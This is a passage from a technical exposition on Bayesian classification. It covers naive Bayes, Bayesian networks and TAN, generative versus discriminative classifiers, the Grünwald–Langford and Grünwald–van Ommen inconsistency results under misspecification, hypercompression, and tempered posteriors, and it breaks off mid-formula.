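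One of these resembles the example above. There are two equally common labels and two independent features, but one feature appears twice. Let p be the probability of the positive label given the duplicated feature alone, and q the probability given the other feature alone. The optimal classifier predicts "positive" when $q > 1-p$, and naive Bayes does so when

$$q > \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

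The two rules disagree in two narrow regions, which cover about 10% of the square of possible values of p and q. With infinitely many copies, naive Bayes would effectively ignore the other feature, and the rules would still disagree on only 25% of the square. These percentages are areas, however, and most of the cases in a real dataset may fall in the regions of disagreement.

Naive Bayes can also give correct labels for conjunctions, where the label is positive only if every relevant feature is present. With two features and all four combinations equally common, each feature is present in one third of negative cases, but the two are never present together, so the independence assumption is false for that class. When both are present, naive Bayes compares 1/4 × 1 × 1 with 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 and gives the positive label a probability of 75%. The true probability is 100%, so the model is underconfident,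 but the label is correct. When either feature is absent, the positive score is zero and the label is also correct. Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes is optimal for conjunctions and disjunctions of any length, assuming that it has seen all the combinations and that they are equally common. They argue that only rather artificial distributions would change the result.

Naive Bayes also fails on some problems no matter how much data it has. When every feature has a finite set of values, its score is a weighted sum of indicators for those values, so it cannot represent a label that is positive when exactly one of two features is present. In an experiment with this "exclusive or" rule and six irrelevant features, its accuracy was 46.1%. Treating the two relevant features as one feature with four values raised accuracy to 100%.

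Naive Bayes can fail even on problems that a thresholded weighted sum of the features could solve. If the label is positive when at least 8 of 25 binary features are present, naive Bayes wrongly predicts "positive" for inputs with 6 or 7. The weights are adequate, and adding a constant to the score corrects the threshold. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, choosing such a constant on the training data raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

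Domingos and Pazzani also tested whether naive Bayes does well only because real features are nearly independent. They compared it with three leading methods of the time on their 28 datasets, training on two thirds of the cases in each of 20 random splits. It was more accurate than the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 19 datasets and less accurate on 9, with average accuracies of 79.1% and 77.2%. Many of the datasets had strongly dependent features, and the average dependence between features in a dataset explained only 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's advantage over C4.5. Naive Bayes was much less accurate on some datasets, such as chess endgames, where it reached 88.0% and C4.5 reached 99.2%.

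Part of the explanation is variance, the error that comes from fitting to a limited sample. Systematic bias in the probabilities doesn't raise the error rate while they stay on the right side of the threshold, but random fluctuations can push them across it. Naive Bayes has few parameters, so its probability estimates fluctuate less. In artificial problems built from sets of rules, with 16 to 64 features, it was more accurate than C4.5 up to about 1,000 examples, even though with enough examples C4.5 would reach zero error and naive Bayes would remain at 30% to 35%.

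### Bayesian networks

The natural repair is to represent some of the dependence. A Bayesian network does this with a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(X_i\mid \mathrm{parents}(X_i)\big).$$

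The graph encodes the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In naive Bayes, the simplest network that uses every feature, the class has no parents and is the only parent of each feature, so the joint distribution is $P(Y)\prod_i P(X_i\mid Y)$. With ten binary features and two labels, naive Bayes has 21 free parameters. A network without any independence assumptions has 2,047, and in most training sets many of its table entries would have few cases or none.

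An algorithm can also learn the graph from data. In *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) first tried this without restricting the graph, searching for the network with the best minimum description length score, which rewards a high likelihood and penalises each additional parameter. With a lot of data, this score agrees with the usual Bayesian score for networks. The resulting classifiers were significantly better than naive Bayes on six of 25 datasets and significantly worse on six others.

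The cause was the score itself. For a case with label y and features x, the log-likelihood divides into two parts:

$$\ln P(y,x)=\ln P(y\mid x)+\ln P(x).$$

Only the first part affects the label, but the second grows much larger in magnitude as features are added. For 36 independent binary features whose two values are equally common, the second part is about −25 nats per case, while guessing uniformly among six labels makes the first part only −1.8. A network can therefore improve its score by describing the features better while getting worse at predicting the label. The unrestricted networks did poorly only on datasets with more than 15 features. On two of these, with 35 and 36 features, the learned networks used only five features to predict the label.

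Scoring only $\ln P(y\mid x)$ would remove this mismatch, but the normalising sum in Bayes' theorem would then connect all the tables, so counting would no longer give the best parameters. The algorithm would have to search for them numerically for every graph it considered, which Friedman and colleagues judged would take too much computation.

### Tree-augmented naive Bayes

Friedman and colleagues instead kept the arrows from the class to every feature and allowed each feature at most one other parent. Their method, tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), has five steps:

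1. For every pair of features, estimate the conditional mutual information $I(X_i;X_j\mid Y)$ from the training data. This measures how much one feature reveals about the other when the class is already known, and it is zero if they are independent within each class.
2. Draw a graph that connects every pair of features, and give each connection its mutual information as a weight.
3. Keep the set of connections that links all the features without forming a loop and has the largest total weight, known as a maximum weighted spanning tree.
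4. Choose any feature as the root and point all the connections away from it.
5. Add the class and draw an arrow from it to each feature.

The tables then come from counting. This procedure finds the tree with the highest likelihood, because the log-likelihood is a constant plus the number of cases times the information that each feature's parents carry about it. By the chain rule,

$$I(X_i;X_j,Y)=I(X_i;Y)+I(X_i;X_j\mid Y),$$

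and the first term on the right is the same for every tree. Only the second term depends on the choice of parent, so maximising its total maximises the likelihood. The time required grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of cases, so there is no need for a long search over graphs.

TAN solves the double-counting example exactly, given enough data. The four copies have the highest mutual information with one another, so the tree connects them. Given the class and one copy, the other three are certain and have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the evidence counts only once. The probability is then 0.375 when the contrary feature is present. TAN can also represent the "exclusive or" of two features. But it fails when the label depends on whether an even number of features is present, out of three or more, because any two of them are then independent within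 each class and their mutual information is zero.

The additional tables need more data. On a dataset of 148 lymphography patients, TAN without smoothing was 66.9% accurate, compared with 79.7% for naive Bayes. Friedman and colleagues then smoothed each table entry as if they had seen five earlier cases with the feature's overall frequencies. Smoothing raised TAN's accuracy to 85.0%, but naive Bayes's only to 81.7%. Over the 25 datasets, smoothed TAN was generally more accurate than naive Bayes and competitive with C4.5.

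Domingos and Pazzani warned that the strongest dependence between features does not necessarily do the most damage. In one artificial problem with six features, naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Joining the most dependent pair into one feature lowered this to 90.1%, while joining the least dependent pair, which cross-validation selected, raised it to 96.9%. Their dependence measure was essentially the one that TAN uses to build its tree. This result does not contradict the TAN paper, because TAN adds a whole tree of connections rather than one. But TAN chooses its tree to maximise the joint likelihood of the features and the label, so it may use connections to model dependence that does not affect the label.

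### The advantage in small samples

Fitting the naive Bayes score to predict the label directly gives logistic regression, so the two are natural to compare. Ng and Jordan explain why naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n examples for n features.

Each naive Bayes parameter is a separate frequency, and the probability of a large estimation error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Under a standard bound, a 95% chance that every estimated frequency is within 0.05 of its true value requires about 2,260 examples of each class for 1,000 binary features and about 3,180, only 40% more, for 100,000.

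The second step is to show that small errors in the parameters rarely change the label. The errors can add up over n terms, so the total log odds must usually be far from zero. This is plausible if a fixed share of the features carries information about the label, because the expected size of the total then grows in proportion to n. If the features are independent, the chance of a total near zero falls exponentially with n. Strong dependence can make the total vary much more, which weakens or removes this guarantee.

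The independence assumption makes fast learning possible. In 1975, Efron compared logistic regression with a generative Gaussian classifier that estimates the covariance between every pair of features. Ng and Jordan point out that this estimate breaks down when the number of examples is below roughly n, the number of features, so the Gaussian classifier cannot learn in log n examples. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by not estimating the covariances.

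In their experiments on 15 datasets, averaged over 1,000 random splits, naive Bayes usually did better with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. In a few cases, mostly very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. The comparison left out regularisation, such as penalties on large coefficients, which often improves logistic regression, so the lead of naive Bayes on small samples could be smaller against a well-tuned model. Kasa and colleagues note that Xue and Titterington challenged the two-stage pattern in 2008, using further experiments and an analysis of statistical efficiency.

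### Generative classifiers without independence

Modern generative classifiers do not need the independence assumption. For a text with words $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, an autoregressive language model can learn

$$\ln P(x\mid y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1},y).$$

This is a Bayesian network in which every word has the label and all the earlier words as parents. A word that is predictable from the earlier text adds little evidence, so a well-fitted model does not count the same information several times. To classify a text, the model computes this sum for each label and applies Bayes' theorem.

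Kasa and colleagues compared generative classifiers with discriminative encoders in 2,835 training runs, on samples of 128 examples or more. The twelve-layer results partly follow Ng and Jordan's pattern. The autoregressive and diffusion models were more accurate than the encoder on small samples, and their advantage shrank as the data increased. But the encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every sample size on a dataset of film reviews with five grades, where larger networks were generally no better calibrated than smaller ones.

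The word "generative" now has several meanings in this literature. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) calls classifiers that score labels with a masked language model "pseudo-generative" because they do not define a normalised joint distribution. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers: Rethinking MLLMs for Action Understanding* (2026), the generative classifiers are multimodal language models that write out the name of an action shown in a video. A discriminative version with one billion parameters was more accurate than a generative one with eight billion. But a classifier that writes out a label still models P(y | x), so this result is not evidence against classifiers that model the input and apply Bayes' theorem.

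Generative classifiers may also rely less on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models on four image benchmarks and an autoregressive model on one text benchmark, all from scratch, and compared them with standard discriminative networks and three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In one of the image benchmarks, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Under shift" means accuracy on the worst-performing group, except for Camelyon, where it means accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital.

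| Benchmark | Usual test data: standard discriminative | Usual test data: generative | Under shift: standard discriminative | Under shift: best discriminative | Under shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
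| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under shift on all five benchmarks, although its lead on CelebA was only half a percentage point. On CivilComments it lost almost 11 points on the usual test data, which is a serious drawback if most future comments resemble the training data.

The cause of the image results is somewhat uncertain, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. However, larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The text benchmark was a cleaner test because Li and colleagues used the same architecture and number of parameters for both objectives. Training on P(y | x) gave 91.4% accuracy on the usual data and 35.7% on the worst group, while training on P(x | y) gave 79.8% and 61.4%.

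Their explanation is that a discriminative network stops learning from most examples once a shortcut classifies them confidently. A generative one must still account for the rest of the input, so it keeps learning from these examples. On CivilComments, the training signal from the majority group soon vanished for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. Modeling the whole input led Friedman and colleagues' networks to discard useful features, but it can help when the training data contain a shortcut.

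This protection does not extend to every kind of disturbance. When Kasa and colleagues deleted random words from test texts, the autoregressive classifier lost 10% of its score after 38% of the words were gone, compared with 51% for the twelve-layer encoder and 54% for the diffusion model. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because random deletion is a different problem from a shortcut that stops working.

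Li and colleagues also found a reversal in a simple Gaussian problem with one genuine feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and many irrelevant features. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance. When the genuine feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 around its class mean of −1 or +1, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight, even with 16 training examples. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on the usual data and under shift, although the genuine feature alone was still enough to classify about 95% of cases correctly, compared with 90% for the shortcut.

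## When more data does not lead to the best classifier

Naive Bayes never learns an "exclusive or" because no choice of its parameters represents one. Bayesian methods can also fail when the model does contain a good classifier with substantial prior probability. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that the posterior may never settle on that classifier, however much data there is. The failure in their example comes from an unlimited number of bad candidates. Log loss and error rate do not conflict there, because the good classifier has the lowest error rate of all the candidates and is also the KL-nearest hypothesis.

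### From classifiers to distributions

Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood, but a classifier that outputs only labels does not have one. Grünwald and Langford use a common conversion, which assumes that classifier c is wrong with the same probability θ on every input:

$$p_{c,\theta}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}1-\theta & \text{if } c(x)=y,\\ \theta & \text{if } c(x)\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Each classifier has its own noise rate θ, with a prior that may be uniform between 0 and 1/2. If c makes k errors in n cases, its likelihood is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, which is largest at θ = k/n. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that maximum is $n\,H(k/n)$, where

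$$H(\mu)=\mu\log_2\frac{1}{\mu}+(1-\mu)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mu}$$

is the binary entropy in bits. One bit is the log loss of a 50% forecast, or 0.693 nats. H rises from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 1/2, so a classifier with fewer errors has a higher maximum likelihood. The same holds for the whole population: the classifier with the lowest error rate μ, combined with the noise rate θ = μ, has the lowest expected log loss, H(μ) bits per case. The conversion therefore looks well suited to finding the best classifier.

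### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

In the example, a fair coin determines the label. The input is an infinite list of binary features $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and classifier $c_j$ outputs feature $x_j$. The good classifier is $c_0$, whose feature differs from the label with probability $\mu_0$.

The other features, from $x_1$ onwards, depend on whether the case is easy or hard, and a case is hard with probability $2\mu_1$. These features all equal the label in an easy case and are independent coin flips in a hard one. Each bad classifier is therefore wrong in half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so its error rate is $\mu_1$, which is higher than $\mu_0$.

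Let $\mu_0 = 0.2$ and $\mu_1 = 0.35$, so that 70% of cases are hard. With the best noise rate for each, the good classifier has an expected log loss of 0.722 bits per case and a bad one has 0.934. The odds against any particular bad classifier therefore grow exponentially with the number of cases, as they would in a small model. But there are always others further down the list that fit the data better by luck.

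### Counting the bits

The candidate classifier with the highest posterior probability is the one with the smallest sum of two terms, the negative base-2 logarithms of its prior and its likelihood. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the classifier that minimizes nearly the same sum, interpreted as the length in bits of a message that describes the classifier and then the labels.

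After n cases, the good classifier has made about $\mu_0 n$ errors, so encoding the labels with its help takes about $n\,H(\mu_0)$ bits. Specifying the classifier under the prior takes a fixed number of bits, for example one bit if its prior probability is one half.

About $2\mu_1 n$ of the cases are hard. The probability that a given bad classifier has been right in all of them is $2^{-2\mu_1 n}$, so a search through a few times $2^{2\mu_1 n}$ bad classifiers will almost certainly find one that has made no errors at all. Its estimated noise rate is close to zero, and its labels cost almost nothing. Its main cost is its prior probability. If the prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, this cost is about $\log_2 k$, or $2\mu_1 n$ bits. The lucky bad classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability when

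$$2\mu_1 n < n\,H(\mu_0), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \mu_1 < \tfrac{1}{2}H(\mu_0).$$

With 1,000 cases, the good classifier needs about 722 bits and the lucky one about 700. The 22-bit difference gives odds of about 4 million to 1 in favour of a classifier that is wrong 35% of the time. This calculation leaves out terms that grow more slowly than n, and chance variation in the difference is about 29 bits at this sample size, so the lucky classifier might not yet be ahead. But the expected difference grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with the square root of n. With 100,000 cases, the expected difference is about 2,190 bits and chance variation is about 290.

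More data thus strengthens the wrong conclusion. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) describes how the posterior keeps most of its mass on a bad model forever, although which bad model keeps changing. The leading bad classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong in the next hard case, and when it is wrong, another takes its place. Anyone who uses the single most probable classifier therefore always has one that seems nearly perfect on past data but is wrong in 35% of new cases.

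If there are only finitely many bad classifiers, enough data eventually leads to the good one. With a million bad classifiers, there would typically be none that still fit all the data perfectly after about 28 cases.

### How much worse the result can be

Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate of the most probable classifier can stay at any value from $\mu_0$ up to, but not including, $H(\mu_0)/2$. The gap between these bounds is largest at $\mu_0 = 0.2$, where the upper bound is about 0.361. The result also holds for MDL and for choosing the classifier with the highest posterior probability after averaging over its noise rate.

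Full Bayes averages the predictions of all the classifiers, and the proof for it needs a different example. Suppose 40% of cases are hard, meaning that every feature, including the good one, is a coin flip. In the easy cases, the good feature always equals the label, while the bad features all agree with one another and are wrong in one case out of twelve. The good classifier's error rate is again 20%, and each bad one's is 25%.

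With 1,000 cases, some bad classifier has been right in all of the roughly 400 hard ones. Encoding that classifier under the prior takes about 400 bits. It has made about 50 errors in the easy cases, so encoding the labels with its help takes another 286 bits, for a total of 686, compared with 722 for the good classifier. Averaging doesn't help, because the bad classifiers that dominate the posterior all make the same errors in easy cases, and no classifier can beat chance in hard ones. This construction works for error rates up to about 25.9% when the best available rate is 20%.

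In a 2004 preprint with the same title, Grünwald and Langford claimed that full Bayes could do as badly as the single most probable classifier. In the 2007 version, they prove the lower figure and thank Marcus Hutter for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem. They still strongly suspect the higher figure is correct but have no proof.

The error rate of full Bayes also has an upper limit. When full Bayes predicts the wrong label, it has given the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit. The bound on the extra log loss from learning holds for any candidate, so the total log loss over n cases is at most about $n\,H(\mu_0)$ bits. The share of mistakes over the whole sequence can therefore exceed $H(\mu_0)$ only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. At $\mu_0$ = 0.2 this guarantee is useless, because it allows 72% errors and a coin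 flip makes 50%. It is more useful when a very accurate classifier is available.

| Error rate of the best classifier | Most probable classifier: can stay as high as | Full Bayes: proven to stay as high as | Full Bayes: upper bound on average mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 14.6% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 25.9% | 72.2% |

### The prior and a rule that converges

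The result requires a prior with a heavy tail, so that classifiers far down the list still get enough probability. For example, one could divide the bad classifiers into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, share each block's probability equally among its classifiers, and let the block totals fall slowly. If the prior instead falls as $1/k^d$, the limit for the most probable classifier drops to $H(\mu_0)/(2d)$. With d = 2 and a best error rate of 20%, the limit is 18%, which is below the best error rate, so the argument no longer produces a failure. With the same d and a best error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.0%, so the most probable classifier can still be wrong about twice as often as the best one.

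The prior probability of the good classifier doesn't matter as long as it is positive and below one. It can be 99.9%, which adds only about ten bits to the penalty on every other classifier. Bayes would fail even if the prior gave the exact probability that each classifier is best. Grünwald and Langford show this by drawing the best classifier at random from the prior and then generating data in which it has the role of $c_0$. Bayes fails whichever classifier they draw.

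Another rule succeeds with the same prior and the same data. It chooses the classifier that minimises the Occam's Razor bound,

$$\hat e(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln n}{2n}},$$

where $\hat e(c)$ is the error rate on the training data and P(c) is the prior probability. The bound comes from a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues: with high probability, the true error rate of every classifier is below its training error plus a penalty of this form, whatever distribution generated the data. Grünwald and Langford prove that the rule's error rate converges to the lowest available for every distribution and every prior that gives each classifier positive probability.

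In the example with 1,000 cases, a good classifier with a prior of one half scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. The lucky bad classifier has no training errors, but its prior of 2^-700, or 700 bits, produces a penalty of 0.50, so the rule rejects it. With more data this penalty stays close to 0.49, because the number of prior bits for a perfect fit grows in proportion to n. Bayes lets one bit of likelihood offset one bit of prior. That rate is right if one of the candidates is true, but here it penalizes a perfect fit too little.

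### How far the result applies

The false assumption is the constant noise rate. When all the other features agree, the label is practically certain, but the model based on $c_0$ still gives it a probability of only 80%. In the original example, $c_0$ is also not the best possible classifier, since following the other features whenever they agree would reduce the error rate to 14%. But the proof still works if $c_0$ is right in every easy case and wrong in two sevenths of the hard ones, so that no classifier could do better and only the noise assumption is false. Grünwald and Langford can also construct failures in which the KL divergence between the truth and the nearest hypothesis is positive but arbitrarily small.

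A Bayesian might object that the method was never designed for a false model. Grünwald and Langford reply that people routinely use it with false models in classification, because they seldom know how the noise arises. Even someone who knows that the noise is uneven may have no practical way to include every possible noise pattern in the prior.

The example must also be compatible with the theorems that guarantee concentration. Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior concentrates on the true candidate if it is one of countably many. When no candidate is true, the theorems usually require the set of candidates to be either simple or convex.

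A set of classifiers is simple enough if it is finite or has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. If this number is 10, the classifiers can label 700 hard cases in at most about $2^{76}$ of the $2^{700}$ possible ways, so a perfect fit by luck is practically impossible. In the example, the VC dimension is infinite, and a perfect fit by luck remains possible however many hard cases there are.

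The set of candidates in the example is not convex either, because it leaves out mixtures of its members. An equal mixture of two classifiers is confident where they agree and gives 50% where they disagree, so its noise rate isn't constant. For convex sets, Li proved in 1997 that a version of MDL converges in expected KL divergence. Grünwald and Langford think this probably extends to Bayesian methods but do not prove it.

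This suggests adding all the mixtures to the model, but a small example shows that doing so can make the labels worse. Each of three classifiers outputs a different one of three features. In every case, one feature chosen at random equals the label, and the other two share the result of a single coin flip. Each classifier alone is wrong one third of the time. The mixture nearest to the truth in KL divergence gives the three equal weights. Half of the time all three features agree, and the mixture is right. The other half of the time two wrong features outvote the correct one, so the mixture's error rate is 50%. Yet its log loss is 0.79 bits, lower than the 0.92 bits of a single classifier. The best rule would choose the minority feature whenever the features disagree, but no weighted vote can do that.

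Another option is to use a much larger model, with a prior over all classifiers and all ways the noise could depend on the input. The true distribution is then among the candidates, and the ordinary consistency theorems apply, but this may require much more data. Decision trees are a practical version of this approach, because people usually estimate a separate noise rate for each leaf. Trees of unlimited size can then represent practically any set of label probabilities.

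Whether the conversion from classifiers to distributions is standard can also be debated. It is a special case of the logistic model that people routinely apply to neural networks and other classifiers with real-valued outputs, but it is less common for classifiers that output only 0 or 1. When Grünwald and Langford described the problem to three Bayesians and asked how they would proceed, all three proposed this conversion, but that is a very small survey. The paper also leaves open whether its result extends to real-valued outputs.

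Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet their exact problem in practice. The example proves that an infinite set of candidates can make Bayesian learning fail even when the prior favours the right one, but it gives little indication of how often this happens with ordinary models.

### The same failure in linear regression

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) looked for the problem in a much more common setting. In their models, the number to be predicted, Y, is a weighted sum of features plus Gaussian noise with constant variance. The simplest model has only an intercept, each further model adds one feature, and the largest has 50. The prior covers all these models and favours the smaller ones.

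They compared two sources of data. In both, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four features, plus noise. In the first, the noise has a variance of 1/40 everywhere, so the model is correct. In the second, a coin flip decides whether a point is easy. Easy points have all features and Y exactly equal to zero, and the rest have a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40, but the variance now varies between points. The model with four features and the right weights is still the KL-nearest hypothesis and still gives the best predictions by squared error, since only the assumption about the noise is wrong.

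Bayesian averaging performed very well when the model was correct. But Grünwald and van Ommen report in their supplementary material that, with uneven noise, its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate until there were about 100 cases. The most probable model had far too many features, and the posterior predictive overstated how accurate its predictions would be. Bayesian averaging eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the largest model had 100 features instead of 50. The extra features made no noticeable difference when the model was correct.

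In a version with polynomials, where the true function is zero everywhere, Bayes overfitted badly with 100 points, about half of them easy. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points, Bayes did very well with the rest. This is surprising because the easy points lie exactly on the line that the method should learn.

These simulations use finite models, so they do not prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that it would with infinitely many features, because recovery took longer as the number of features grew. They also show that an infinite model violates one of the weakest known sufficient conditions for concentration. This makes their argument more plausible, but the posterior may still converge when such a condition is violated.

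The effect weakened but persisted when the easy points had a small variance. A prior recommended in the regression literature worked well with 50% easy points but failed when somewhat more of the points were easy. Non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of features, including the Akaike information criterion and various forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so the difficulty is not specific to Bayesian methods.

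In their 2014 report on these experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that further study was needed to see whether anything similar happens with real data. In 2017 they cited preliminary work by De Heide on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and on air pollution in London. Both datasets appear to have uneven noise, and standard Bayes overfitted on both.

### Hypercompression

These results seem to contradict the bound on the extra log loss from learning, which grows only about as fast as log n in the regression problem. If the log loss is always nearly as good as the best candidate's, it is strange that the predictions are so much worse by squared error.

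This happens because the posterior predictive is a mixture, which can behave very differently from each of its components. The posterior can satisfy the bound by concentrating near the best candidate, or by spreading over many poor candidates whose mixture has a lower log loss than the best single one. Grünwald and van Ommen call the second case hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. It cannot happen in expectation in a convex model, because the mixture is itself a candidate and so cannot be closer to the truth than the nearest candidate.

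In the regression problem, each candidate has the same noise variance everywhere. The posterior predictive also includes uncertainty about the weights, which adds variance where the features are large and none where they are all zero. A mixture of complicated models with low noise can therefore have very low variance at the easy points and higher variance elsewhere, which resembles the true pattern. If its variance at an easy point is a tenth of the best candidate's, its log loss there is about 1.15 nats lower. These reductions outweigh the increases from poor predictions at the other points, so the mixture's total log loss is lower even though its squared error is higher.

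In one simulated run, the posterior predictive had a lower total log loss than the best candidate until about 100 cases, and at about 90 cases its advantage was more than 30 nats. This would be very unlikely if the model were correct and the data came from a candidate drawn from the prior. The probability that the posterior predictive assigns to the data, divided by the probability that this candidate assigns, would then have an expected value of at most one. By Markov's inequality, the posterior predictive's log loss would be lower than the candidate's by K nats or more with probability at most $e^{-K}$, which is below one in ten trillion for 30 nats.

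Van Ommen notes that hypercompression also explains the classification failure. In the example with error rates of 20% and 35%, the classifiers that have fitted all the data so far give the same label in easy cases and different labels in hard ones. Their mixture therefore gives the right label a probability near 100% in easy cases, where the log loss is almost zero, and about 50% in hard cases, where the log loss is one bit. Since 70% of cases are hard, the average is 0.70 bits per case, compared with 0.722 for the good classifier. The mixture has lower log loss because its probabilities reflect which cases are hard, but in those cases it makes no use of the one feature that is right 80% of the time.

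Grünwald and van Ommen see no reason to abandon standard Bayes for someone who only needs a low log loss. They propose SafeBayes for squared error and reliable estimates of it. SafeBayes chooses a learning rate w from the data and usually sets it below 1 when hypercompression occurs.

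## Changing the update: weaker likelihoods and other losses

SafeBayes alters Bayes' theorem, so it needs a justification other than the theorem itself. One way to justify it is to show that the ordinary posterior solves an optimisation problem, whose terms a user can then change.

### Bayes' theorem as an optimisation

Let $L(\theta) = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$ be the total log loss of candidate θ on the data. Give every possible distribution q over the candidates the score

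$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[L(\theta)] + D(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where π is the prior. The first term is low when q favours candidates that fit the data, and the second is low when q stays close to the prior. Writing out the KL divergence gives

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}}\right] = D(q\,\|\,\text{posterior}) - \ln\!\int \pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

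because $\pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$ is the prior times the likelihood. The last term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals the posterior, so the posterior has the lowest score.

In the earlier example of a sender whose mail is spam either 90% or 60% of the time, the posterior after one spam message put weight 0.6 on the 90% rate and 0.4 on the 60% rate. That posterior scores 0.288, the unchanged prior scores 0.308, and putting all the weight on the 90% rate scores 0.799.

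Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, use this result to justify the posterior without assuming that the model is true. They interpret the prior probability of θ as the probability that θ has the lowest expected loss. With log loss, the candidate with the lowest expected loss is the KL-nearest hypothesis, which can exist whether or not the model is true. The prior probability is usually interpreted as the probability that θ generated the data, which makes little sense if no candidate did.

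The argument has four main premises, and each has its opponents.

- Beliefs about the nearest candidate are a sensible object of inference. Bissiri and colleagues cite Goldstein, who wrote in 1981 that Bayesian analysis has "no obvious meaning" when the model is known to be false. A Bayesian who agrees would look for a better model instead.
- The loss of q is the average loss of its candidates. Someone who predicts with the posterior predictive cares about the loss of the averaged prediction, which can be much lower and is what stacking optimises.
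- Updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. Bissiri and colleagues prove that this coherence requirement forces the penalty to be the KL divergence. Anyone who tunes the update by cross-validation gives up this requirement.
- Log loss is the right measure of fit. Jewson notes that it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. A user who knows the costs of errors may prefer those costs.

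The derivation makes the posterior a coherent belief about the nearest candidate, but it doesn't guarantee that the posterior will concentrate on that candidate. The score still gives fit and prior equal weight, the same weighting that favoured the lucky classifiers in Grünwald and Langford's example.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest change to the rate of exchange is to multiply the log loss by a learning rate w. The minimiser is then the generalised posterior,

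$$\pi_w(\theta \mid D) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^w.$$

The tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power w, equals the prior when w = 0 and the ordinary posterior when w = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give the data less influence than the ordinary posterior does. Values above 1 sharpen the posterior, a common practice with Bayesian neural networks.

Suppose a dataset has 20 messages, 12 of them spam, but only ten are distinct because each appears twice. With a uniform prior on the spam rate, the ordinary posterior has a mean of 59% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and it gives an 81% probability that most mail is spam. Raising the likelihood to the power w = 0.5 gives a mean of 58%, a standard deviation of 14 points and a probability of 73%. This is the same posterior as the ten distinct messages, six of them spam, would give with the ordinary update.

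A smaller w doesn't change which candidate has the lowest log loss. In the earlier example with candidates at 45% and 95%, setting w = 0.5 reduces the typical odds for the first candidate after 20 cases from 27,000:1 to about 165:1, but the predicted label is still wrong.

In Grünwald and Langford's example, by contrast, the good classifier has the lowest expected log loss. Setting w = 0.5 halves the number of bits needed for the labels but not the number needed for the prior. With 1,000 cases, the good classifier's total falls from about 722 bits to 361, while the lucky one still needs about 700, nearly all of them for its prior. The lowest total among the bad classifiers is about 448 bits, for one that is somewhat lucky and not too far down the list, so the good classifier now has the lowest total overall.

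There is a general condition for when w is small enough. Let θ\* be the KL-nearest hypothesis. The central condition requires that, for every candidate θ,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\bar w}\right] \le 1,$$

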